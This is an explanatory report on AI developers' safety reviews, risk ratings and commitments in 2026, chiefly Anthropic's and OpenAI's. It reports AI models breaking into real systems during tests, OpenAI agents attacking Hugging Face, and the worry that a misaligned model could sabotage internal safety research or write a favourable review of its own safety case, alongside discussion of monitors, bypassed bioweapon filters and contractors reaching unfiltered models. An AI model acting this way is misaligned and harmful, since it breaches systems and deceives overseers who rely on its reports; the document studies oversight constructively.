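The review was slow compared with the pace of development. METR officially began work on March 6 and published the result on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not use it or redact anything.

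Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. METR's most useful objection was that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction, a possibility the report had missed. Six months later, faster progress of this kind triggered part of Anthropic's policy.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", without a new calculation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but had become less certain of them.

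Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the higher rating but thinks the incidents weaken Anthropic's argument more than the company admits. Anthropic argues in part that monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model. Yet it discovered that its models had broken into real systems only when it reviewed old tests, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

That search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in every 47,000 runs. A member of the US House of Representatives complained in a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including which models and dates the search covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, and how close one model had come to obtaining money. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell how significant the low rate is.

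They also can't tell how much the risk rose, because neither "very low" nor "low" has a published number. In the hypothetical example, if the starting chance doubled, it would justify spending about $14 million more a year on protection, and if it rose tenfold, it would justify $46 million more.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly after the new rating, although it had no plans to release its most capable model, which Axios calls Model 2. Withholding the model may offer limited protection, because Anthropic still uses it internally, where a misaligned model would have the best chance to sabotage safety research. Mowshowitz also suggests that the company may have specialised the model for internal work, in which case not releasing it may be a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

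### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed that a safeguard against biological weapons had not been working for some users. Anthropic's *classifiers*, programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models.

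The Next Web explains that someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw an alert. Companies outside Anthropic had vetted the contractors, and many of these companies could not have screened out even someone with basic skills who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic admits that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them testing the models for dangerous behaviour.

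After finding the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and its own teams had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

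Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is reasonable but not conclusive. Although thirty conversations were clean, about one in ten of the 378 could still be concerning, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could have used a job testing safeguards as cover. The search could also have missed any conversation that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

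The more important finding for the review process is that February's report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk at all. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating to "low". Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests it checks, but 2 percent of such requests come through a route where it is off. About 3 in 100 dangerous requests then get through, three times as many as the filter's test results imply. Even with a perfect filter, 2 in 100 would still get through until someone found and closed the unguarded route.

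A reviewer could look for such routes by listing every way to reach a model and sending a mock dangerous request through each to see whether the filter blocks and records it. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other problems of this kind. It published the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap.

An outside tip revealed a second failure in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from the tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

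### A 24-minute review by Claude

Anthropic also had a version of its Mythos 5 model review the August report's draft section on misalignment. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

Claude's review began by disclosing its conflict of interest, then described the section as candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

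- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned, although it could have published a less detailed account.

The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report anyway, putting its own timetable ahead of correcting a section it agreed was too reassuring.

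The review takes only 24 minutes, so a developer should probably run one on every draft. But it is least reliable when the danger is greatest, because a badly misaligned model could write a favourable review of its own safety case, and a second copy of the model would be misaligned too. The criticisms are useful because staff can check them against the records. The overall judgement that the section was faithful deserves much less weight.

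The human reviewers had more independence but far less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review, done for METR, as relatively lightweight. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could again have vetoed publication. Their review appeared on October 20, more than two months after the report. When the report came out, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

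### Two thresholds, one rewritten and one met

A threshold is supposed to make a company act before an incident forces it to. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

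Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the danger it is concerned about. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all others. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic may have improved the definition, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if each risk report also gave the result under the old one.

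The threshold for automated research led to a different outcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, after four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR attributes about 80 percent of the increase in speed to Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors.)

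Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic found too much missing from METR's assessment, and that other critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. McCandlish's reason is plausible, because faster progress is itself part of the danger, but the redactions still leave readers having to trust METR's judgement.

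Anthropic revealed its own conclusion in documents for its share sale, three versions of which Zinner compares. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts. On November 9, it had concluded in its technical report on Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold by itself.

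Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. According to GovAI, it commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Zinner lists several of these plans:

- recording all critical AI development work, and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models
- ambitious research on security
- systematic checks of whether models are aligned, including examination of their internal workings
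- internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined

Anthropic's earlier policy would have required more because it included the promise to pause. The company dropped that promise in February, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A forecast set off the November commitments, which is how a threshold based on expectations should work. But Anthropic also faced other pressures. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin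 on November 19, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important risks. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same decision at the same time without METR or the share sale.

### The 20 percent pledge and OpenAI's pause

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team would work on how to control AI much more capable than people. The pledge did not depend on a threshold or an incident. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that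 OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Altman later described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company. That interpretation makes the pledge easier to keep, because many kinds of work can count as safety. The original wording also promised 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, that amount is only 2 percent of the current total. A pledge is much easier to check if it states the amount, the team and the date, and if someone outside the team's management reports what the team received.

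In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety. Possible reasons include its agents' attack on Hugging Face some weeks earlier and its announcement that same month of its first model with a Critical level of ability.

Public pressure was also growing. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk then supported slowing down, while President Trump and other technology leaders opposed it. An incident, a threshold and public pressure all came before or at about the same time as OpenAI's decision, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered most.

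### What Anthropic's delay achieves

In April 2026, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That same month, it closed the filter gap and learned about the contractors' key. The timing suggests that these incidents influenced the decision, though Anthropic may have planned the move earlier.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

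Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and presented these steps as a demonstration of principles that should become law, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, but the policy did not require a delay. By the company's own account, then, the delay was mainly a judgement about the pace of progress and an attempt to influence governments and rivals.

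In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of the training delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

If the model's release in the invented case also slips by six weeks, the delay costs about $190 million by the earlier estimate. A postponement of two and a half days for a danger with an expected loss of $100 million a year saves about $0.7 million, or about $7 million if the starting chance is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. On these assumptions, postponement alone cannot justify the delay.

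The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its systems safer. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, the extra work would have to cut that year's risk by about 19 percent to make up for the delay. With a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, the improvements would have to last more than a year. The AI Futures Project's figure measures how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer Anthropic will be when it does. The delay might also be worth more if it persuades rivals or governments to act.

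The 14-day wait slows research less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 10 percent faster than the old one did, they lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting. The wait gives staff time to look for problems before the new model helps build its successor. How useful that time is depends on what they test and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

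### What a share of computing power can show

Companies often describe their commitment to safety as a share of staff or computing power. A share can show whether a company kept a promise, but not whether it stopped adding protection at the right point.

The share of computing power used for safety can change even when the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power, six of them for safety. If it pauses 40 units of training and leaves those machines idle, the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent. If it instead doubles everything except safety, the share falls to about 3 percent. Comparisons between companies also depend on which total is used. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent is a share of the computing power it uses for AI research. For a company that devotes 55 percent of its computing power to research, that would be 3.3 percent of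 the total.

Measuring safety work by computing power also misses much of it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Checking whether a filter is on for every group of users takes very little computing power, but could have closed the eleven-month gap much sooner.

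Even a perfect measure of spending would leave out how effective the spending is. In the invented case, tripling the cost scale hardly changes the best budget but triples the expected loss that remains, and at a still higher cost scale protection is not worth buying. Two companies with the same income could therefore spend the same share of it on protection, and one could be spending the best amount while the other was wasting its money or needed a different safeguard.

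Figures on what protection achieves are more informative, but they can be misread too. Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Its monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents that month. A rate that low could mean the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor misses most misbehavior. To tell the difference, Anthropic would have to plant known bad actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches.

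The same approach would help developers decide how to use resources. Before moving another 5 percent of its computing power to safety, a developer could ask the team what the last 5 percent achieved, such as how many planted attacks the monitor now catches that it used to miss. If it achieved almost nothing, the developer should try a different kind of protection before adding more of the same. If the team is still finding serious faults quickly, the developer has probably stopped too early, whatever share it already uses for safety.
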